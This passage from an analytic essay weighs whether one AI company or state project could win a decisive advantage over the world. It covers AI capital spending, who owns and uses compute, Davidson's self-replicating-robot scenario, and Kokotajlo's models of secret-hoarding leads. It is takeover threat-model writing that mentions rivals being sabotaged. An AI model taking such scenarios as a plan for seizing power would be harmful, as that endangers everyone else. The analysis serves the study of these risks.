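- The effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capabilities, which they put at 6.5. They measure capabilities on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, and on this estimate a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.
- The effect of more capable AI on research. Nobody has measured it well, so they asked how large it would have to be.

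Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them 4 times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have to make them roughly 10 times as productive. The 9% estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely exaggerated and human labour is only one input to research.

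They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research is 1.9, the highest of Chan and colleagues' central values, the threshold falls to about 8%, slightly below the estimated 9%. The two papers measure research input differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a plausible change to one number could reverse the result.

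In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. An AI could do that without setting off an intelligence explosion if each successor were only slightly better than the last.

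Better software could also enlarge a company's budget. More capable AI brings in customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory and note that a single company can benefit from it without any visible effect on the wider economy. But they expect it to be slower than the software loop. A company that relied on it would grow into the kind of large spender Christiano described, so its success would not contradict his premise.

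The acceleration might also be limited to a few fields. Computers can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI may improve fastest at coding, mathematics and the design of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could then accelerate while the economy hardly changes. A large lead in algorithms would not necessarily give a company a large lead in running factories or fighting a war.

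### One company against the rest of the world

A company with a monopoly on the best AI would not by itself produce half of the world's goods. In an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asked how such a company might reach that share. In his scenario, a company automates AI research before its competitors and makes a burst of rapid progress. It then protects its monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. For a few months or years, it controls nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality.

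The company must use that time to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and factories. It can't buy that much, because Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion, and even spending $1 trillion a year would not come close. It would need capital that can reproduce itself, such as robots that build more robots and robot factories.

Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and still has nine months before it loses its edge. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

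$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. The company would have started the nine months with about a quarter of one percent of the world's physical capital.

The result depends almost entirely on how fast physical capital doubles. The company would end up with about $23 trillion if it doubled every two months, compared with $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year. Davidson expected it to double about once a year soon after the arrival of AI that can do everything people can, so he considered the company's success plausible but unlikely. Success would also require that no government step in.

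He later revised the essay and now thinks the calculation should start from the far more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Rivals that had only reached human-level AI by then would still be well behind, and the company would have had better AI and more time to experiment with robots. Monthly doubling is more plausible under those conditions.

A reader also pointed out that the doubling time didn't have to be a month from the start. If growth kept speeding up as the robots improved, the company could begin with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still finish in nine months. Davidson accepted that the scenario was more plausible than he had first thought, but said he would still bet against the company on economic grounds.

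One of Davidson's remaining doubts concerned firms like ASML and TSMC, whose machines and expertise the company would need to grow that fast. They might demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, hire its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the company directly. Davidson replied that replacing ASML would take many months even with much better AI, and the company would have only nine.

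Davidson's company clearly breaks Christiano's rule in physical capital, because it starts with almost nothing and ends with more than everyone else combined. It may not break the rule in AI chips, because if it keeps its monopoly by buying most of the world's AI compute, it already holds more than half of the most important input before the robots start to multiply. It could afford this only if chips were still cheap compared with what they would soon be worth, which is the mispricing that Christiano said somebody would have to explain.

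## How much of the world's spending goes to AI, and why it is not more

Whether AI chips are still cheap in this sense depends on how much the world spends on them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital expenditure on AI (companies' spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres) would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is a little under 1% of world output, so the world is close to the top row of the illustrative tables, where half of the decisive inputs cost a large state about 2% of its output.

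Four American companies do most of the spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what they told investors in October. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent 84% more than a year earlier.

The companies that make the best-known AI models earn far less than this. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected its own to be $35 billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies as revenue and OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share.

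The table compares these sums with the annual output of the United States (about $32 trillion), China ($20 trillion) and the world ($120 trillion, a more accurate figure than the round $100 trillion used earlier).

| Yearly sum in 2026 | Amount | Share of US output | Share of Chinese output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure, worldwide | $1 trillion | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
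| All capital expenditure of the four largest spenders | $730 billion | 2.3% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| All capital expenditure of Amazon | $220 billion | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $88 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| US federal spending | $7 trillion | 22% | 35% | 6% |
| Chinese output | $20 trillion | 63% | 100% | 17% |
| US output | $32 trillion | 100% | 160% | 27% |

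The company rows overstate spending on AI because they include everything the companies build. About a third of what Amazon spent in the third quarter went to parts of the business other than its cloud division. American cloud companies also often build data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so some of the money leaves the country. The shares of US output therefore show only the size of these sums relative to the American economy, not how much of that economy is AI.

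### AI spending and the great state projects

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of US output. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, and the four companies now spend nearly three times that share. AI spending is very large for peacetime, but a country that thinks its survival is at stake can spend far more. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States put roughly two fifths of its output into the war, which would be about $13 trillion a year today.

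The Manhattan Project and Apollo were also single projects, whereas competing companies split the AI spending. OpenAI, which probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is 0.16% of US output, less than half of the Manhattan Project's share.

Berg and Ho considered a US government project that combined the private sector's AI chips and spent as large a share of US output as the Apollo program did, or about $244 billion a year. They estimated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

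They reached this figure in two ways. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. (Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit for comparing AI chips.) The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027.

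The estimate leaves out how such a large buyer would affect chip prices. Berg and Ho also warned that the government might start the project only in a crisis that cut off the supply of chips, such as a war over Taiwan. Developers would need time for smaller test runs before they could train anything so large.

Private companies have since passed the spending in this scenario. The four largest together spend three times as much, and Amazon alone nearly matches it. A government that started a project of Apollo's size today would add less money than the industry already spends, and would mainly contribute a single chain of command. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, which would bring the growth of AI training forward by about a year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a rival that kept up that pace could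 match the pooled project's starting size about a year later.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

Companies that own AI chips don't always use them for their own AI projects. Google's cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as selling Google's own AI, gets about half of the company's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all of what they use. The next table shows how much compute the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the equivalent of 16 million H100s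 was running worldwide, which assumes that new chips take three months to install.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's running AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
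| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used less than two fifths of the total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies that run freely available models, and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

These figures give a rough idea of what pooling would achieve. If the US government had combined the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, the project would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. If the government had instead taken every AI chip bought by the five largest owners, the project would have had about eight times as much as OpenAI, but the owners' other customers would have had nothing. Berg and Ho's figure lies between the two.

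The leading developers' share is growing. Epoch AI describes a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share reaches two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI alone would pass one half in early 2031. As a developer gets closer to using all of the world's AI compute, it can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

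Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, that each of the two or three largest developers would use between 15% and 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. His forecasts have held up well so far, and the misses were mostly too low. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million. He expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion only in 2027, but spending is already approaching $1 trillion. He also expected the leading company to earn $45 billion in 2026, somewhat less than Goldman Sachs expects for Anthropic. Even in AI 2027, a scenario of extremely fast progress, the leading company never gets near half of the world's compute.

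### What a majority of AI compute would cost now

If AI chips and data centres are the decisive inputs, then *c*, the share of world spending that goes to the inputs in the formula *s* × *c* / *n*, is now about 0.8%. Buying half of them would cost about $500 billion a year. For the United States, which produces 27% of world output, that is 1.6% of its output, or about 7% of the federal budget. For China it would be 2.5% of output, but China can't simply buy the chips, because US export rules forbid the direct sale of the most advanced ones to Chinese companies, though these companies can still use them remotely, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

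A budget of $500 billion a year is more than twice Amazon's entire capital expenditure. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was expected to be the largest in history. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* put the expected proceeds from the listing and an accompanying private sale of shares at about $85 billion, which would pay for two months of that budget.

A single year of such spending would not be enough either. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling, a project that starts with no compute and buys half of all new chips will have a third of the stock after one year and 44% after two. To get past one half, it would have to buy more than half of the new chips.

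A buyer that large would also push up the price. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and it suspects that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic caused much of the rise. Buying a majority would therefore cost more than $500 billion, as Christiano's premise about prices implies.

So no single company can afford a majority of the world's AI compute, but the largest are short by only a factor of two or three. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spend about $590 billion a year, which would be enough if they had one owner and spent all of it on AI. The gap is not obviously closing. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year. If both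 figures are right, SpaceX will account for about a fifth of the total, much as Amazon does now.

One reading of Kokotajlo's argument is that 15% of the inputs may be enough to win outright, which would cost only $150 billion a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already spend more than that, although none of them puts it all into one AI project. Google has owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute without coming anywhere near world domination, so that much hardware is clearly not decisive with the AI systems of 2026.

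### Why spending is not higher

The simplest explanation for the low spending is that the inputs are not yet decisive. Premise 2 only requires them to be expensive by the time someone is about to win. If AI capital spending kept growing by about 70% a year, the recent rate at the largest companies, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in less than five years and a fifth in six.

A company's chances of winning outright would shrink as AI spending grows. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to take in $636 billion in 2030, enough to pay for half of the AI capital expenditure of 2026. But if the world's AI spending grows 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, and half of that would be over $4 trillion. A company that hopes to win by buying a majority of the inputs has to do so while a majority is still cheap. That would work only if AI became decisive within a few years and most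 other buyers did not expect it.

Spending is far from certain to keep growing like this. The four largest companies had $62 billion left in the past year after paying for their investments, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. Epoch AI thinks companies could keep more than doubling AI spending each year beyond $1 trillion only if AI began to make the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

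#### Investors may not believe it

In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model of an economy in which AI takes over more tasks as people invest in chips and research. A planner in the model chooses the investment that makes people best off over time. With the standard settings, the planner invests many times what companies were actually investing. But the planner knows in advance how the technology will develop and counts every benefit, no matter who receives it, while real investors have to guess and care only about the benefits they receive themselves.

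Share prices suggest that investors give little weight to an outright win. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The world's physical capital is worth roughly $400 trillion, by Davidson's figure. If investors gave the company a 1% chance of eventually owning all of it and expected to keep their stakes, that chance alone would be worth about $4 trillion before any discount for risk and delay.

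The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at interest rates instead. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they reason that people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should reduce saving and push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the standard model,

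*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g* / *σ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If *σ* is 1 and people expect growth of 30% a year, the real interest rate should be above 30%. In early 2023, when the three first made the argument, long-term real rates were no more than a few percent. They concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy, for better or worse, within the next 30 years.

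One reply is that somebody who foresees extinction gains little by betting on it, since there will be no time to spend the winnings. They could still borrow and spend now, but few people can borrow large sums for decades at close to a government's interest rate. Another reply is that people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. That may mean that investors came to expect slower growth, or that they thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. The fall in yields is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth.

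If markets are wrong about AI, the exception to Christiano's premise applies, and the inputs are selling for less than they will soon be worth. But even if a project's leaders recognise this, they still need money from investors and lenders who don't in order to buy half of the inputs. In October 2026 Musk said that debt markets had largely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. He had an interest in saying this, because he was explaining why SpaceX could still borrow. The scepticism that keeps chips cheap also makes a very large purchase hard to finance, which gives an advantage to companies with a lot of their own cash and to governments, which can tax.

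#### The returns may be impossible to keep

Investors could also believe that AI will be enormously valuable but doubt that its makers will get much of the value. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* gives several reasons for doubt. Models that anyone can download are on average only about four months behind the best private ones. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of quality fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026. On Vercel, a service that passes developers' requests to different AI models, downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April.

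Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of customer spending through Vercel, and a Morningstar analyst argued that total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut if usage kept growing as fast as it has. But Anthropic's costs don't fall with its prices. The company has disclosed about $900 billion in spending commitments, roughly half of it due by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

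Investors would find it even harder to profit from world domination. A company about to achieve it could hardly promise its shareholders a reliable share of the proceeds, because no court could enforce the promise afterwards. Investors should therefore pay for the profits they expect from selling AI and almost nothing for the chance that the company will dominate the world.

This may be the explanation Christiano asked for. Chips can stay cheap relative to their strategic value even when investors judge the commercial prospects correctly, because a strategic advantage is worth little to shareholders, though it is worth a great deal to governments, which don't need to profit from avoiding conquest. On this account, the low price lasts only until a few large governments come to see AI as decisive and start bidding. The premise about spending would then hold because of governments rather than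 investors, and the price would rise just as buyers who could outbid any company entered the market.

#### Chips and power take time to build

Supply limits how fast the industry can expand. According to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026), the supply of chips and memory is the limit on SpaceX's plans. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centres. Dean expected the packaging of finished chips and the production of their high-speed memory to limit growth in the number of AI chips to about 65% a year.

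These delays explain why the world doesn't have more AI compute, but they don't fully explain why it isn't spending more. Christiano's argument about prices implies that if buyers thought chips were decisive, a shortage would make them far more expensive, and a 30% rise in rental prices is far less than that. Long contracts and suppliers' preference for rationing chips among regular customers may have kept prices below what some buyers would pay, but probably not many times below. Most buyers in 2026 evidently want chips so they can sell AI services.

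### Whether the market leaves economies of scale unused

Christiano thought that if the largest project made the best use of each dollar, only a gigantic market failure could keep money from flowing to it. By 2026, some companies were renting chips to their rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent chips to it and sell its models, although Google also competes with it. A company that falls behind can therefore earn money from its chips by renting them to one that uses them better, without merging with it.

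There is little sign that all of this flows towards the largest project. OpenAI used nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in $33 billion and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to figures that Asianet Newsable takes partly from a press report. The two companies' accounting differs, Anthropic added a lot of compute during the year, and revenue is not the same as research progress. Even so, a project with very large economies of scale should not lose its lead in sales to a smaller one so quickly. This counts against the idea that a project with 15% of the inputs could beat the owners of the other 85% through size alone.

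AI developers pass up some savings by staying separate. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, and its competitors spend heavily on much the same work. If two developers merged, they could train one model instead of two and use the freed chips for something new. At 2026 prices, half of OpenAI's compute budget is about $25 billion. Duplication on that scale is expensive, but it isn't a gigantic market failure. Founders who don't want to work for each other, competition law, and customers who want a second supplier are enough to explain it. If AI took a fifth of world spending and developers still duplicated half of their work, the waste would run to trillions of dollars a year, and investors and governments would have a much stronger reason to end it.

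Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that companies stop growing largely because people are hard to coordinate. Employees have their own aims, so a large company spends much of its effort on supervision, incentives and internal politics. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do whatever people can do. If a company replaced its staff with AGIs that all shared their owner's goals, most of that effort would be unnecessary, and the company could keep growing without becoming less efficient.

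If he is right, the small advantage of size among today's developers is a poor guide to a time when AI does most of the work. Mergers would then be far more worthwhile than they are now, and a country that allowed them could gain on one that kept its companies apart. The argument depends on the AIs sharing their owner's goals, because a company would have to supervise AIs that had their own aims much as it supervises people. Large organisations also make mistakes because the people at the top don't know what is happening at the bottom. AIs could pass information along faster and more honestly, but thousands of copies of one system would tend to misread it in the same way.

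## Keeping discoveries secret or selling them

A project with a modest budget might still pull ahead if it could use others' discoveries while nobody else could use its own. Christiano's third premise rules this out. The premise matters most for a lead in software, because a rival that learns a better training method can use it on its own chips within months.

### How a hoarder gets ahead

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard can use the most ideas. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of ten rivals has hoarded 50. The rivals have up to 500 secret ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, compared with the leader's 1,100.

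In the version from *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a project's speed is also proportional to the number of ideas it can use, so the leader in this example would progress about 5% faster than each rival.

### What secrecy costs

The model leaves out how a project pays for its inputs. Christiano's main objection was that a project needs chips, power and machinery from the rest of the economy and has to sell something to pay for them. He thought this would be true even if every discovery were public. A project that keeps its technology in-house therefore depends on its backers for money.

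Rapid growth would make those backers relatively poor. Suppose a rich company can pay for a tenth of the world's AI research this year. If spending on AI research triples every year and the company's budget grows by 10% a year, after three years it can pay for only 0.5%. Kokotajlo came to accept that a hoarding project would lose ground during a general boom. He wondered whether AI research might speed up well before the rest of the economy did, which would give existing fortunes more time. Wei Dai thought this possible only if AI progress depended more on insights than on compute, and if companies were far-sighted enough to give up short-term profits, though he doubted that companies were so far-sighted.

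Secrecy has other disadvantages too. Kokotajlo's review lists several reasons why a lead might grow, including that a well-known leader attracts talent and investment, and that a product with more users yields more data. A secret project gets little of either benefit.

Kokotajlo originally answered that investors and parent companies will fund losses for years. As of 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

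That was easier to believe when the sums were smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Both companies sell access to their models, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's sales at a yearly rate of more than $65 billion in August. A company that wanted to match Anthropic's compute in secret would need about $40 billion a year, with no sales to fund it, and $160 billion the following year if the growth continued. Amazon or Google could afford $40 billion, but $160 billion would take up most of either company's investment budget.

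Wei Dai suggested a better answer: a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works. Google had done this for years with its search engine, and OpenAI and Anthropic now do it with AI. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on computers the company controls. Christiano's premise is therefore too strong if it means that a project must choose between revenue and secrecy.

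#### A government can tax the boom

Kokotajlo's other answer was a secret project that a government funds by taxing the AI boom. Such a project would not lose out to companies that sell their discoveries, because their taxes would fund it.

If a country's companies receive half of the world's AI revenue and the government takes a fifth of that for its project, the project gets 10% of the world's AI revenue every year, however fast the industry grows. A private backer's share would shrink as the industry grew. The government also doesn't have to promise anyone a return, and its military is used to keeping technology secret.

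This is a good reason to expect a project that hoards its discoveries to belong to a state with a sizeable AI industry, since a government with few AI companies at home has little to tax. But a tenth of the world's AI revenue wouldn't buy more compute than everyone else has combined, so the project would still need better ideas to win.

A government would also find it easier to keep one project's discoveries secret than a whole industry's. Kokotajlo recalled that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought AI projects would leak far less than whole economies.

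### Why a lead shrinks when progress speeds up

A few months after the 2019 post, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument that none of his critics seemed to have noticed. He had mixed up two ways to measure a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of ideas that the leader can use and the follower can't. A *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

Suppose the leader is keeping 30 ideas secret. If the follower gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the leader a little under four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

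The next table compares this lead with the one Kokotajlo thought a winner would need, which was thirty years at the speed of the Industrial Revolution and proportionally less at higher speeds.

| Speed of progress | Ideas a follower gains in a year | Lead from 30 hoarded ideas | Lead needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 10 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times faster | 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
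| 100 times faster | 1,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

In every row, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs. The original argument took the three-year lead from the top row, where such leads are fairly common, and wrongly assumed that the leader would still have it in the middle row, where it would be enough.

His earlier example has the same problem. After five years, the leader there could use 555 discoveries and the runner-up 550. The runner-up gained 110 discoveries a year, so it was about 17 days behind.

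#### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo explained the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

Suppose every project keeps all its discoveries secret and each project's stock of ideas doubles every year. If the leader has 200 ideas when the follower has 100, then three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind.

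If projects publish most of what they find, the follower does better. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research and finds the other 10% itself. Public research then speeds up both projects, so the technological gap between them still grows a little, but the leader's lead measured in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

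He thought this nearly reversed his original conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead. He still thought an outright win was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past.

#### Whether ideas or time decide who wins

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to win depended on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo said it might. He had assumed that the lead in clock time mattered, and that the lead needed to win would shrink as progress sped up. He had no data showing that the number of years needed had fallen as the number of ideas found each year rose, though he would have liked to see some.

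The table shows what would follow if the reader is right. The leads in its last column are all worth 300 ideas, so a project would need 300 more ideas than its rivals however fast progress was. Faster progress would then not reduce the leader's advantage. But the leader would still have to get from 30 hoarded ideas to 300 by finding a large share of the new ideas itself and keeping them secret.

An advantage takes time to use. Davidson's company needed nine months of superiority to multiply its robots. A project whose rivals will catch up in 11 days might have time for a cyberattack, but it could hardly build a factory, however many ideas it has.

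Counting ideas also wrongly treats them as interchangeable. Another reader expected progress to come in bursts, as researchers turn to a new capability and find the easy improvements first. A project could then be far ahead in one capability and ordinary in the rest. Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world probably requires many capabilities, so the bursts might average out across projects, though he wasn't sure. A project with a single overwhelming weapon would not need many capabilities.

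### How long a secret has to last

Kokotajlo did not give up on companies entirely, since he still thought that one with 30% of the relevant research could probably win.

A simple calculation shows when he could be right. Suppose a company makes a share *f* of all discoveries and each one stays secret for *T* years, until it leaks or somebody else finds it again. Everyone else publishes at once. The company's hoard then holds *T* years of its own discoveries, and its clock-time lead is

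*f* × *T*

The speed of research does not affect the result. If research is ten times as fast, the stock of secret discoveries is ten times as large, but followers also gain ideas ten times as fast.

If secrets last two years, a company that makes 30% of the discoveries is about seven months ahead, and one that makes 10% is about ten weeks ahead. By Kokotajlo's rule, seven months is enough to win when progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, but far too little when it is 10 times as fast. Ten weeks is too little at either speed. At the slower speed, the company that makes 30% of the discoveries would need a three-year lead, which would require each secret to last ten years.

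Much therefore depends on whether secrets last as long when research speeds up. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent, because the people and institutions would still be human. A reader of the 2019 post added that a slower team might not have time to learn to use stolen code as well as the team that wrote it. Another reader expected this learning to speed up along with everything else.

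Independent rediscovery is a harder objection to answer. If every project's research runs ten times as fast, rivals should find the leader's ideas for themselves about ten times as soon. *T* and the lead then both fall to a tenth of what they were. Kokotajlo's example of a company with 30% of the research is therefore most plausible if rivals usually learn the leader's secrets through people and only rarely rediscover them independently.

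### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on how long AI leads last comes from *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and from Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates the lag with its capabilities index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and calculates how long ago the world's best model was no better. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar method with a different index. Epoch AI has also measured skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence separately (*Open-weight models*).

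| Followers | Period | What the tests measure | Average or latest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model | June 2026 | General capability, on a different index | 3.4 months |
| Best open-weight model | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
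| Chinese models | Since 2023 | General capability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

These lags are mostly at or near the bottom of the 0.3-to-3-year range that Kokotajlo assumed. They also overstate any one company's lead, because its closest rivals are other American companies. In Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so four points is less than four months of progress.

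The faster progress is, the less time a given lead in capability lasts. By the same figures, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026, which is nearly seven months of progress at the current rate. If progress became ten times as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would be three weeks.

(The four months in the table is shorter than seven because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up when it is not clearly worse. If the model's score has to be higher, the lag is six months.)

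#### Reasons to think the true lag is longer

Developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may not be real, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions sometimes have faults. Even so, a true lag of six to eight months would fit the cyber results better than a lag of four months.

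The usual method also measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, which may differ from how long the followers will need to catch up. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, the same as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. The best private model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the clock-time lead is the time the followers will need to gain the other nine points. They could be quicker than the leaders were if they can copy them, or slower if they run short of chips.

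In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the measurement also depends on whether one compares the follower with the next model above it or the next one below, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the followers have matched. He expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up".

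Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The choice of tests must explain much of this disagreement. A 2.7% gap in scores is also consistent with a lag of several months if scores rise by only a few percent in that time.

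On either account, nobody has kept a lead of even two years over the rest of the world. This is evidence that AI secrets don't last long when leading companies sell access to their best work and many of their followers publish theirs, as they do now.

### How followers keep up

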